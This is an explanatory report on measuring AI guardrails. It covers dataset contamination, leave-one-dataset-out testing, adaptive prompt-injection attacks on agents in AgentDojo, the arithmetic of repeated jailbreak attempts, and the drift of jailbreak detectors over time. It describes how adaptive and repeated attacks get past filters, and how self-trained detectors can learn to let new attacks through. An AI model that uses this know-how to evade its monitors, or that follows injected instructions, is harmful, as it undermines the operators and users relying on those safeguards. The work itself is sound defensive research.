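*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) avoids the labelling problem by testing the same 100 harmful requests in plain form and in three disguises. An eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard blocked 72% of the requests in plain form but only 50%, 20% or 12% when disguised, depending on the disguise. The harm requested was the same each time, so the disguises must have caused the drop. But only the plain requests resembled the model's training data, so the experiment can't show whether the disguises were difficult in themselves or just unfamiliar.

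The direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the test prompts. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety classifier, reports that 899 of the 900 prompts in one public test were in the classifier's training data. The classifier had an F1 of 0.997 on that test, and its developers discarded the score as memorisation. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that its developers' training data contained 27.1% of a Russian set of prompt injections, 10.0% of S-Eval's attack set and 3.2% of ToxicChat. Their search could not detect translated or disguised copies, so the true overlap may be larger. An outside tester can run such a search only if the developer publishes the training data.

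### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A company that trains its own guardrail can choose which data to train on and which to keep for testing. Usually, it shuffles all the labelled prompts, trains on most of them and tests on the rest. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows that this gives far too favourable a result when the prompts come from a handful of collections, because every collection then appears in both the training and the test data.

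Fomin, who works at Zenity, gathered 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract secrets, and harmless material such as office emails. He merged two datasets that share a format, leaving 17 for this test. His classifiers are linear probes. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

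Leave-one-dataset-out testing works as follows:

1. Set aside one dataset, such as the office emails.
2. Train a classifier on the other 16.
3. Use it to score the prompts in the dataset set aside.
4. Put that dataset back, set aside the next one and train a new classifier from scratch.
5. After 17 rounds, combine the scores. Each one now comes from a classifier that had no training on that prompt's dataset.

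Fomin compares the methods by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For the probe on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out. The probe therefore scored the harmless prompt higher in about 4 of 1,000 pairs with random splits and 88 of 1,000 with datasets left out. Across four language models, random splits overstated the AUC by 0.080 to 0.165.

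Six of the datasets come with their own official test prompts, which are new to the classifier but come from the same source as its training data. Fomin compared the error rates on these with the error rates when he left out the whole dataset. Four of the six are shown here:

| Dataset | Errors counted | Same source in training | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | Missed attacks | 0.5% | 20.6% |
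| Enron (office emails) | False refusals | 0.8% | 17.4% |
| Jayavibhav (half attacks, half harmless) | Both kinds | 5.5% | 30.9% |
| SafeGuard (30% attacks) | Both kinds | 2.1% | 3.3% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences between them mean little. But a classifier could meet both a 95% minimum catch rate and a 1% maximum false-positive rate on the official Mosscap and Enron prompts, yet miss both by a wide margin when those sources are not in its training data.

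The results also vary widely across the left-out datasets, six of which contain only attacks. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections aimed at AI agents, but less than 95% in each of the other five. It caught 90.8% in AdvBench and only 42.8% in HarmBench, even though both consist largely of direct harmful requests. A probe on a smaller model, Qwen-3.5-2B, caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

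### Clues tied to a dataset

With a random split, a classifier can improve its score by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so for those eleven the source determines the label. A classifier can learn to label anything laid out like an Enron email as harmless. Every Mosscap prompt includes the same system prompt with the same secret password, so the classifier can also learn to label any prompt containing that text as an attack.

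To test how recognisable the sources are, Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. He used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal numbers down into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. The classifier was right 96.6% of the time.

He then looked for features that were useful only because a particular dataset was in the training data. For each feature, he divided its weight in a classifier trained without dataset i by its weight in the classifier trained on everything, and took the lowest result over all datasets:

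retention = minimum over i of (weight without dataset i ÷ weight with all datasets)

If a feature's weight is 2.0 with all the data and 0.3 without the office emails, its retention is at most 0.15. Fomin treats a feature with retention below 0.5 as a shortcut. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 (28%) were shortcuts in the Llama classifier and 22 (44%) were shortcuts in a classifier based on Google's Gemma-3-27B. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. For Llama, the share of shortcuts is 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

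Eight of the 14 Llama shortcuts mostly indicated which dataset a prompt came from and did little to separate attacks from harmless prompts. The other six separated them only because of the particular mix of datasets. One of these six kept 3% of its weight when Fomin left out the Jayavibhav dataset.

Removing all 14 shortcuts barely changed the AUC, because other features made up for them, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the drop in performance. He also tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, and none closed the gap. One removed the directions in the model's internal numbers that best identified the dataset. It raised accuracy on one set of email injections by 21 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34, which suggests that the clues to a prompt's source dataset overlap with real signs of an attack.

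Similar clues can affect a test made entirely of new prompts. When Waibl and colleagues first ran their benchmark, a small model from the company Mistral had the highest catch rate by a wide margin, about 97%. An uncensored Mistral model had generated part of the test. After the researchers paraphrased those prompts with an unrelated model, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. They concluded that it had been detecting statistical patterns typical of text from its own model family.

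### Specialised filters and general models

Classifiers trained on collections of attacks may learn the quirks of those collections, so a capable general model might cope better with unfamiliar attacks. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested this in early 2025 with a benchmark called BELLS. It contains 990 plain prompts, divided equally into harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. Most of it is kept private so that developers can't tune their products to it. The study asked six general models to label each prompt 0 for harmless or 1 for harmful, and compared their answers with those of five specialised filters.

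GPT-4 did best, catching about 87% of both the plain harmful prompts and the jailbreaks, with 1.5% false refusals. The best specialised system was NVIDIA's NeMo, which itself relies on an older general model, GPT-3.5. It caught 86% of the plain harmful prompts and 80% of the jailbreaks but refused 19% of the harmless ones. LLM Guard, from the company ProtectAI, caught 80% of the jailbreaks and almost none of the plain harmful requests. (The paper's summary table seems to have the columns for plain prompts and jailbreaks the wrong way round, judging by its breakdown by type of harm.)

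Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that many specialised filters recognise the surface patterns of known jailbreaks rather than harmful content, and that detecting varied misuse requires general ability. The title refers to the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that general methods with more computing power tend to outperform specialised designs. They recommend building filters on top of strong general models.

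One objection to this conclusion is that LLM Guard and Meta's Prompt Guard, another filter that missed nearly all the plain requests, specialise in jailbreaks and injections. An operator could use such a filter only for jailbreaks and rely on the main model to refuse plain requests. Mariaccia and colleagues reply that a real filter faces every kind of misuse. They also found that main models are not reliable enough for this, since Mistral Large answered more than half of the prompts it had correctly classified as harmful.

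A detector can appear to have memorised public data when it was actually tested on prompts it wasn't built to catch. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a ProtectAI detector had a perfect F1 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data but an F1 of zero on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, and attributes the difference to memorisation. But when Fomin tested a ProtectAI detector of the same version, it caught 74% of jailbreaks and none of the plain harmful requests. JailbreakBench's harmful prompts are plain requests, so a detector built for injections could score zero on them without having memorised anything.

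GPT-4 may also have had an advantage in BELLS because it assigned the first labels. People reviewed the harmful and borderline prompts, but Mariaccia and colleagues accept that some bias may remain. A general model's performance also depends on its instructions. Fomin used one Llama model as a judge with four sets of instructions, and the model's catch rate on injections hidden in other material ranged from 11% to 93%. The instructions that produced 93% also led it to refuse 19% of harmless prompts.

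Using a large general model to check every request also adds expense and delay. An operator can reduce both by having a smaller general model check a larger one.

Another dispute is whether it matters if a guardrail refuses harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. If ordinary users almost never write such prompts, an operator may not mind refusing them, and might care only about catching very harmful requests at a very low false-refusal rate on real traffic. But novelists and role-players do write elaborate prompts, and a filter that blocks all of them is reacting to the style. The BELLS score leaves out harmless jailbreak-style prompts.

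The newer benchmark by Waibl, Mariaccia and colleagues includes them and covers 33 systems. Its results are more mixed, and the researchers describe them as refining the bitter lesson rather than confirming it. On plain harmful requests, the best specialised filters now match the best general models and are typically about five times faster. General models do better on jailbreaks, mainly because they refuse fewer harmless requests written in jailbreak style (a median of 14%, against 50% for specialised detectors). Two specialised detectors did best on prompt injections.

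More capable models did not reliably catch more attacks. Within a model family, newer or larger models mostly improved only by refusing fewer harmless prompts. On the hardest of the 13 jailbreak techniques, 17 of 19 systems caught fewer than half of the attacks, so general models and specialised filters share some weaknesses.

### What a held-out test can estimate

A held-out test gives a rough range for a guardrail's catch rate on new attack families, which is otherwise unknown. In the constructed release test, if a tenth of live attacks came from new families, the live catch rate could be between 86.4% and 96.4%. If the guardrail caught between 42.8% and 98.9% of those new attacks, the range for Fomin's Llama probe across its attack-only datasets, the live rate would be between 90.7% and 96.3%.

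This narrower range holds only if the next new family is no harder than the hardest dataset left out, which no held-out test can establish. The testers already knew the attacks in Fomin's datasets and Young's 145 prompts, although the models had not seen them. Fomin warns that his method understates the gap when the datasets have similar origins, and that it does not measure resistance to adaptive attackers, who change their attacks in response to the defence. A set of left-out attacks also goes out of date as real attacks change.

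A left-out dataset may not be very new to the model if a similar one stays in the training data. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. For jailbreaks and for injections hidden in other material, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. About a tenth of the benchmark consists of harmless prompts duplicated exactly across datasets, so the false-refusal rates in his test may be slightly too low.

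Leave-one-dataset-out testing also evaluates a training method rather than a finished guardrail. Each round produces a different classifier, whereas a company would normally release one trained on all the data. An operator who buys a finished guardrail can't retrain it 17 times, so they have to test it on private prompts, as Young did.

A held-out test is most useful when the guardrail does badly. If a guardrail misses half the attacks in a family its testers already understood, the operator has good reason to reject it or add other safeguards.

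## A US government test of AI agents with known and new attacks

The held-out prompts in the previous section were new to the guardrails, but nobody had adapted them to the guardrail under test, as an adaptive attacker would after seeing which prompts it let through. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an experiment showing how much this can change test results.

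CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* tests prompt injections against an AI agent in AgentDojo, ETH Zurich's public test bed mentioned earlier. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. In each scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and something the agent reads along the way, such as an email or a file, contains instructions for a harmful one. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the harmful task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks.

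The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the workspace tasks, and tested them on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need detailed knowledge of the system an agent works in.

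The fixed test correctly showed that the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor, but that improvement did not extend to the new attacks. The experiment can't show how much of the jump from 11% to 81% came from adapting the attacks to this model, because skilled red teamers might have written attacks that worked equally well on other models. That distinction hardly matters to a company deciding whether to release the agent.

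CAISI also looked individually at five harmful tasks, ranging from sending an innocuous email to a stranger to stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the tasks varied widely in both their success rates and the damage a successful attack would do. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program was both easy and dangerous. The average doesn't show this, just as the overall catch rate in the constructed release test didn't show the weakness in family F.

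The U.S. AI Safety Institute concluded that shared tests need continual repair and expansion, that evaluations have to adapt to each new system, that results for individual tasks can be more informative than an average, and that testers should try attacks more than once. It acted on the first conclusion by fixing bugs in AgentDojo and adding harmful tasks, and it released the code as *AgentDojo-Inspect*.

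### From a model's resistance to a filter's catch rate

CAISI tested the model's own resistance to injections, without a separate filter, so 11% and 81% are not a guardrail's miss rates. The lesson about choosing test attacks still applies to guardrails. Developers can train a filter, like a model, to recognise the attacks on a fixed list, and an attacker who can see what gets through can search for attacks that neither recognises. Adding a filter may make that search harder, since an attack has to get past both the filter and the model.

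More direct evidence comes from He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, who tested filters and other defences on AgentDojo. Their fixed attacks came from existing lists. For the adaptive attacks, they used six automated programs that observe how the defended agent behaves and keep revising the injection. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against an agent running on Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba:

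| Defence | Fixed attacks, average | Adaptive attacks, average | Strongest adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard, a filter | 3.3% | 33.8% | 50.0% |
| Prompt Guard, a filter | 10.3% | 27.9% | 57.5% |
| MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections | 3.5% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| RETA, the researchers' own trained model | 2.9% | 2.9% | 7.5% |

PIGuard cut the success rate of the fixed attacks to a tenth of what it was without a defence. It did not appear to hinder ordinary use, since the agent completed 63.9% of clean tasks with the filter and 61.9% without it. But it gave no measurable protection on average against the adaptive attacks. The same thing happened on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, where adaptive attacks succeeded 18.8% of the time on average with PIGuard and 14.2% without it.

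The fixed and adaptive columns are not directly comparable. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, which they chose because the undefended model was already vulnerable in them. Across the seven existing defences, the highest success rate against each averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. The highest rate against the undefended model also rose, from 46.2% to 57.5%, so some of the increase probably reflects harder cases and stronger attacks in general. That can't explain PIGuard's result, though. It faced the same cases as the undefended model in each column, but the highest rate against it rose from 5.7% to 50%.

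RETA's results show that adaptive attacks don't defeat every defence. Its developers trained it to check whether each action follows from the user's task, using attacks found by an automated attacker. In an earlier trial, they simply added such attacks to the training data, and the success rate of one unseen attack family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The automated attacker kept reusing two templates that worked, so the model learned little about other kinds of attack. RETA's training rewards the attacker for variety. Its worst result, an attack success rate of 7.5%, is based on 3 successes in 40 cases. The exact method from the release test gives an upper bound of about 18% for the true rate on similar cases.

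*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, by Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), had already argued that published evaluations overrate such defences. Several developers had tested theirs mainly on a single injected instruction, and many had skipped adaptive attacks. Jia and colleagues want developers to make a "best-effort attempt" to defeat their own defences before claiming they work. They point to earlier research on fooling image classifiers and similar systems, in which other researchers often broke new defences soon after publication.

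Their second complaint is that AUC, the ranking measure Fomin used, doesn't show whether a detector's threshold is a good one. A deployed detector has to block or allow each text at a fixed threshold. On one benchmark, Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.92 but flagged 89% of the clean texts. Another detector, Attention Tracker, had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on both benchmarks but missed 69% of the attacks on one. On the other, it made no errors until the researchers adapted their attacks to it. It then missed between 66% and 96%, depending on how much of the injected text they allowed themselves to change. This test used only 50 cases, and the adaptive attacks required access to the detector's internal calculations, which operators of commercial services usually keep private. He and colleagues' attack programs needed no such access.

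In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues likewise found that stronger adaptive attacks got past jailbreak and prompt-injection defences that had looked robust in earlier tests.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Adapting an attack takes several tries, and even an attacker who learns nothing from a block can simply try again. Suppose a guardrail catches 96% of attacks, as in the constructed release test, and the tries are independent. The probability that it catches all of 20 tries is 0.96²⁰, or about 44%, so the probability that at least one gets through is

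1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 56%

The attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 17 tries, and a 98% chance in 100. To keep that chance below 5% over 20 tries, the guardrail would need a catch rate of about 99.74%. Showing such a rate with 95% confidence would take nearly 1,170 independent attacks, even if the guardrail caught every one.

Tries by the same attacker are rarely independent. If a guardrail always gives the same verdict on the same text, sending that text 20 times is no better than sending it once. Small changes to the wording may not help much either, because some requests are easy to detect in any wording and others are hard. After 10 blocks, the attacker's request is more likely to be one of the easy ones to detect, so the 11th try has less than a 4% chance of getting through.

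*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this by letting the success rate vary from request to request according to a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. The average success rate is α/(α + β), and the correlation between two tries at the same request is r = 1/(α + β + 1). The probability of at least one success in N tries is then

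1 − [β/(α + β)] · [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] · … · [(β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)]

For large N, the probability that every try fails shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), much more slowly than the exponential decline with independent tries. With an average catch rate of 96%, the chance of at least one success is:

| Tries | r = 0 (independent) | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
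| 20 | 56% | 36% | 14% | 4% |
| 100 | 98% | 60% | 19% | 4% |

In the last column, one request in 25 always gets through and the others never do. Repeating the same request doesn't improve the average attacker's chances, but anyone who has a request that works can reuse it at will or share it.

Published measurements mostly fall between the extremes. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that strong injections succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on the first try, 33.6% within 10 tries and 63% within 100. If the tries were independent, the rates would have been 38% within 10 tries and 99% within 100. With a correlation of 0.1, the formula above gives 28% and 66%, fairly close to the measured rates.

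CAISI's result implies a much stronger correlation. CAISI ran each attack on the five harmful tasks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% for a single try to 80% for at least one success in 25. Independent tries with a 57% chance each would almost never fail 25 times in a row, but about a fifth of these attacks did. CAISI repeated the same attacks, so only random variation in the model's output could change the result.

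Newer models resist prompt injection better. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% on the first attempt and 2.0% within 15. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are 3.1% and 20.0%; if the attempts were independent, the second would be about 38%. Attack success also depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

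The formula assumes that an attacker has the same chance of getting through on every try. An attacker who learns from each block can do better than the formula predicts. If the catch rate started at 96% and fell by half a percentage point with every try, the chance of getting through within 20 tries would be about 84%, compared with 56% for an attacker who learns nothing. A test that repeatedly sends a fixed list of attacks would not detect this effect.

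### The testers' skill and budget

An adaptive test is limited too, because it covers only the attacks its testers had the skill and budget to find. When He and colleagues ran six attack programs against PIGuard on the same 40 cases, the weakest succeeded 22.5% of the time and the strongest 50%, so a team with only the weakest would have reported less than half the success rate that the strongest achieved. They used only 40 of the 420 cases because each one requires a long search.

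Tests with more people and more money can cover more attacks, but not all of them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent did the harmful task and, in nearly all scenarios, also kept it out of its final answer to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

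The number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas that worked. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the results, so the models might have looked safer in a competition without them. The 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 is about a ninth of the 4.7% that Gray Swan measured for the same model. The two tests used different scenarios, but much of the gap is probably because the 0.5% is an average over all attempts, while Gray Swan used strong attacks.

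The competition overstated the danger in one respect, because participants could see the conversation leading up to the injection and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas real attackers usually have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That is reasonable given how much the participants knew, but more skilled attackers could still succeed more often.

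The objection is correct, but it weakens fixed tests more than adaptive ones, because a fixed test includes no search for new attacks. An adaptive test at least shows what attackers can do with a known amount of effort. A pass is meaningful only if the testers report that effort, for example as a number of tries or, as in a later section, hours of red teaming.

Testers on a small budget may get more for their money by attacking the most resistant system they can. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, while the reverse was uncommon. All 13 models failed at least once, and the institute again concludes that security tests have to keep changing.

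The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's browser agent in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to attackers about as capable as the ones in the test.

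## A jailbreak detector over ten months of user traffic

The attackers in the previous section adapted to one system at a time, but most people who want to jailbreak a chatbot can more easily copy a published prompt. As new prompts become popular and old ones stop working, the attacks a service receives change from month to month. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on prompts from the first month of a ten-month period in 2023, then tested it on the other nine months without updating it. At a false-refusal rate of 0.1%, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

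A company that required a catch rate of at least 95% would have released this detector with almost five points to spare. By the last month, its catch rate would have been just below 95%, although nobody had changed the detector.

### Where the dated prompts came from

Privacy concerns keep AI companies from readily sharing user traffic, so the researchers built their dataset from public sources. It contains 19,650 harmless prompts and about 3,900 jailbreaks, each dated between February and December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a public record of people's conversations with a chatbot.

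About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The Internet Archive saved 188 copies of the site during the period. The researchers used the vote counts in these copies to estimate how popular each of 76 jailbreaks was on each day, then drew ten a day at random. About half the draws imitate novices, who use the best-known jailbreaks, so a jailbreak's chance of selection was proportional to its total votes. The rest imitate experienced users, who follow trends, so a jailbreak's chance was proportional to how fast its votes were rising.

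Another 900 or so come from JailbreakHub, a collection gathered from Discord, Reddit and prompt-sharing sites. Its labels were too unreliable to train a detector on, so the researchers went through 2,674 of its prompts with keyword searches and by hand, and discarded about two thirds. Many of the discarded prompts were role-play scenarios that worked for only one purpose.

Most of the remaining jailbreaks are templates with a gap for a harmful request. The researchers filled each gap with a different one, so the detector could not succeed by memorising requests. They also searched WildChat for jailbreaks. A model answered every prompt, and a moderation tool flagged about 1,200 of the answers as toxic. The researchers read the prompts that led to those answers and found 54 jailbreaks. Any jailbreak whose answer the tool did not flag is still in the dataset, labelled as harmless.

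The harmless traffic is therefore real, but the attack traffic is mostly simulated based on votes. The paper describes the whole dataset as real user interactions, but among the jailbreaks, only the 54 from WildChat came from recorded conversations. The 3,000 simulated attacks use just 74 templates, because the random draws never picked the other two. With about 40 prompts per template, these attacks contain much less information than 3,000 independent ones would.

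Nearly all the attacks come from two sources and all the harmless prompts from a third, so the detector may have partly learned to recognise the source, as Fomin's probes did. That would inflate every catch rate in the study, but it would hardly explain a decline over time, because the sources stay the same.

### Training on the past and testing on the future

If the researchers had split their prompts at random, the detector would have trained on jailbreaks from December before being tested on those from March, and the decline would not have shown up. Earlier computer-security researchers had made the mistake of splitting data this way with other kinds of detectors.

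In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that machine learning is good at finding things that resemble its training examples, but a system for detecting break-ins to computer networks is supposed to find attacks nobody has seen. Training it on labelled examples assumes a closed world, in which the examples cover every case that could arise.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on malware detectors. It tested two published detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. With random splits into training and test data, the detectors had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Malware comes in families of close variants, and a random split is likely to put at least one member of each family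 in the training data. In real use, the training data has no examples of new families.

The same study describes a less obvious mistake, which is to take the harmless and malicious samples from different periods. A detector can then score well by telling old software from new. Piet and colleagues avoided this by taking all their prompts from the same ten months.

Fomin's method of leaving out whole datasets gives an idea of cᵤ, the catch rate on new attack families. A split by date instead estimates the overall live catch rate, including the effect of the share of new attacks, because old attacks stay in the test for as long as people use them. This estimate holds only if the dated prompts resemble live traffic.

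### How far the catch rate fell

Piet and colleagues built their detector by training Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, to classify prompts. The table shows its catch rates at two false-refusal rates, with and without the weekly retraining described below:

| Detector | Test period | Catch rate at 1% false refusals | Catch rate at 0.1% false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged after the first month | Nine months | 98.0% | 95.8% |
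| Unchanged after the first month | Last month only | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | Nine months | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | Nine months | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | Last month only | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The 5.5% miss rate in the last month was measured at a false refusal rate of 0.1%. At a false refusal rate of 1%, the unchanged detector missed only 2.5% that month. An operator could therefore hide more than half the decline by lowering the threshold, but the detector would then refuse ten times as many harmless requests. For the earlier example of a chatbot with 10 million requests a day, false refusals would rise from 10,000 to about 100,000 a day.

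The last month's figures are based on few prompts. If the prompts are spread evenly over the ten months, the last month has about 390 attacks and 2,000 harmless prompts. A 5.5% miss rate is then about 21 attacks, and a 0.1% false-refusal rate is two prompts. The researchers ran their main experiment ten times and report the unchanged detector's nine-month average as 95.8%, plus or minus two points, but their figures for the last month come from a single run. The decline is too large to be due to chance in that run, but another run might have given a miss rate of 4% or 7%.

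This decline could have come from a few new attacks that the detector always missed or from many that it sometimes missed. By the formula for the live catch rate, the new attacks made up about 5% of attacks in the last month if the detector caught none of them, and about 11% if it caught half. The change seems to have been gradual, because the detector's lowest score for a jailbreak each day fell slowly over the months.

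### Retraining on the detector's own labels

The obvious remedy is to retrain the detector regularly on recent prompts, but paying people to label every prompt is too expensive. Piet and colleagues tried letting the detector do the labelling (self-training):

1. People label all the prompts from the first month, and the researchers train the detector on them.
2. For the next week, the detector classifies each new prompt as an attack or as harmless.
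3. At the end of the week, the researchers treat all of these verdicts as correct and add the prompts to the training data.
4. They retrain the detector on everything collected so far and use the new version for the following week.

This worked as well as retraining on human labels. Over the nine months, the detector caught 99.7% of attacks with a false refusal rate of 0.1%, and nobody labelled a prompt after the first month.

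An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, familiar jailbreaks score about 0.95 and a reworded version scores 0.7. The detector still blocks the reworded version and correctly labels it an attack. After retraining, that wording also scores about 0.95, and the next rewording scores 0.7 again. Without retraining, the second rewording might have scored 0.45 and passed. The method works as long as each change is small enough that the current detector still recognises the attack.

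But when a completely different attack scores 0.2, the detector lets it through and labels it harmless. Retraining on that label lowers the attack's score further, and each use of the attack adds another example that trains the detector to allow it.

The researchers found the limits of self-training by making the initial detector worse or retraining it less often. All the catch rates below are at 1% false refusals:

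| Set-up | Unchanged | Retrained on own labels | Retrained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels, retrained weekly | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, retrained weekly | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, retrained monthly | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, retrained every two months | 98.0% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| TinyLlama, a smaller model, one month of initial labels | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
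| Only a final classifying layer trained, one month of initial labels | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

With human labels, every version reached at least 99.7%, so wrong labels must have caused the lower results in the middle column. In four of the six set-ups, the self-trained detector did worse than the unchanged one. But the comparison depends partly on the threshold. At 0.3% false refusals, the detector that started with one week of labels and retrained weekly caught 97.3%, compared with 95.5% for the unchanged one.

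The cost of retraining grows every week with the training data. To reduce it, the researchers retrained the detector only on the half of the prompts about which it was least certain. Its catch rate at 1% false refusals fell to 97.8%, slightly below that of the unchanged detector. The detector probably also mislabels these prompts most often.

Self-training also leaves the operator without a reliable measure of success. A detector tested on its own labels will score 100%, because every attack it missed is labelled harmless. Piet and colleagues could measure the true catch rate only because they had labelled the whole dataset themselves.

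They also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or try to get around it. Someone who knew that it trained on its own verdicts might be able to influence what it learned. Even without this problem, regular retraining has not always been enough in malware detection. *TESSERACT* (2024), the longer version of the Android study, reports that retrained classifiers may still perform inconsistently over time.

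### Monitoring for prompts that work on many requests

Piet and colleagues' second remedy is meant for attacks that look like nothing in the training data. It uses no labelled examples. Instead, it looks for what universal jailbreaks have in common, which is that the same prompt gets a model to answer many different harmful requests. They call this active monitoring, and it has four steps:

1. The main model answers the user's prompt, and a moderation tool checks the answer. If the tool finds nothing harmful, the process ends there.
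2. A language model separates the harmful request from the rest of the prompt.
3. The system puts ten other harmful requests in its place, each asking for a different kind of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a test model. The researchers chose requests that the model normally refuses.
4. The moderation tool checks the ten answers. If they contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system classifies the original prompt as a jailbreak.

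Counting kinds of harm avoids a common false positive. Some long prompts lead the model to ignore the substituted request and give the same harmful answer every time. All ten answers then show only one kind of harm, so the system does not flag the prompt.

On the main dataset, active monitoring was clearly worse than the retrained detector. With 1% false alarms, it caught 81.5% of jailbreaks, or 95.9% of those that got a harmful answer. It did better on two kinds of computer-generated attack that were missing from the dataset, AutoDAN and GCG:

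| Attacks | Caught by active monitoring | Caught by the retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN, 1,600 prompts | 40% | 9% |
| GCG, 1,200 prompts | 59% | 12% |

About three quarters of these prompts got a harmful answer. Among those, monitoring caught 51% and 79%, while the detector caught 10% and 14%.

The researchers did not add these attacks to the detector's weekly retraining. If they had, about nine in ten would have entered the training data labelled as harmless, and the detector would have learned to ignore them, even though it had caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks in a nine-month test.

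Monitoring can start only after the model has answered, so it finds attacks that have already worked. Checking each suspicious prompt takes eleven more calls to language models, one to separate the request and ten to test it. On a service with 10 million requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 100,000 false alarms daily, far more than analysts could read. Piet and colleagues suggest using the method to flag possible new threats for analysts, but doubt that its labels are accurate enough for automatic retraining.

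The detector can also miss an attack if the moderation tool doesn't flag the harmful answer, because the process then stops at the first step. The separation step often fails when part of the prompt is nonsense, which explains most of the missed computer-generated attacks. A jailbreak written for a single request fails when tested with ten others, so the detector misses it by design. Missing these single-request jailbreaks matters most when the information is very dangerous, because an attacker may need only one answer.

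The two remedies miss different attacks, so the researchers also combined them. When monitoring checked every prompt the detector had let through, the catch rate rose from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false-refusal rate from 1% to 1.1%. The gain is small because the dataset contains few abrupt changes. It would probably be much larger on traffic with attacks like AutoDAN and GCG.
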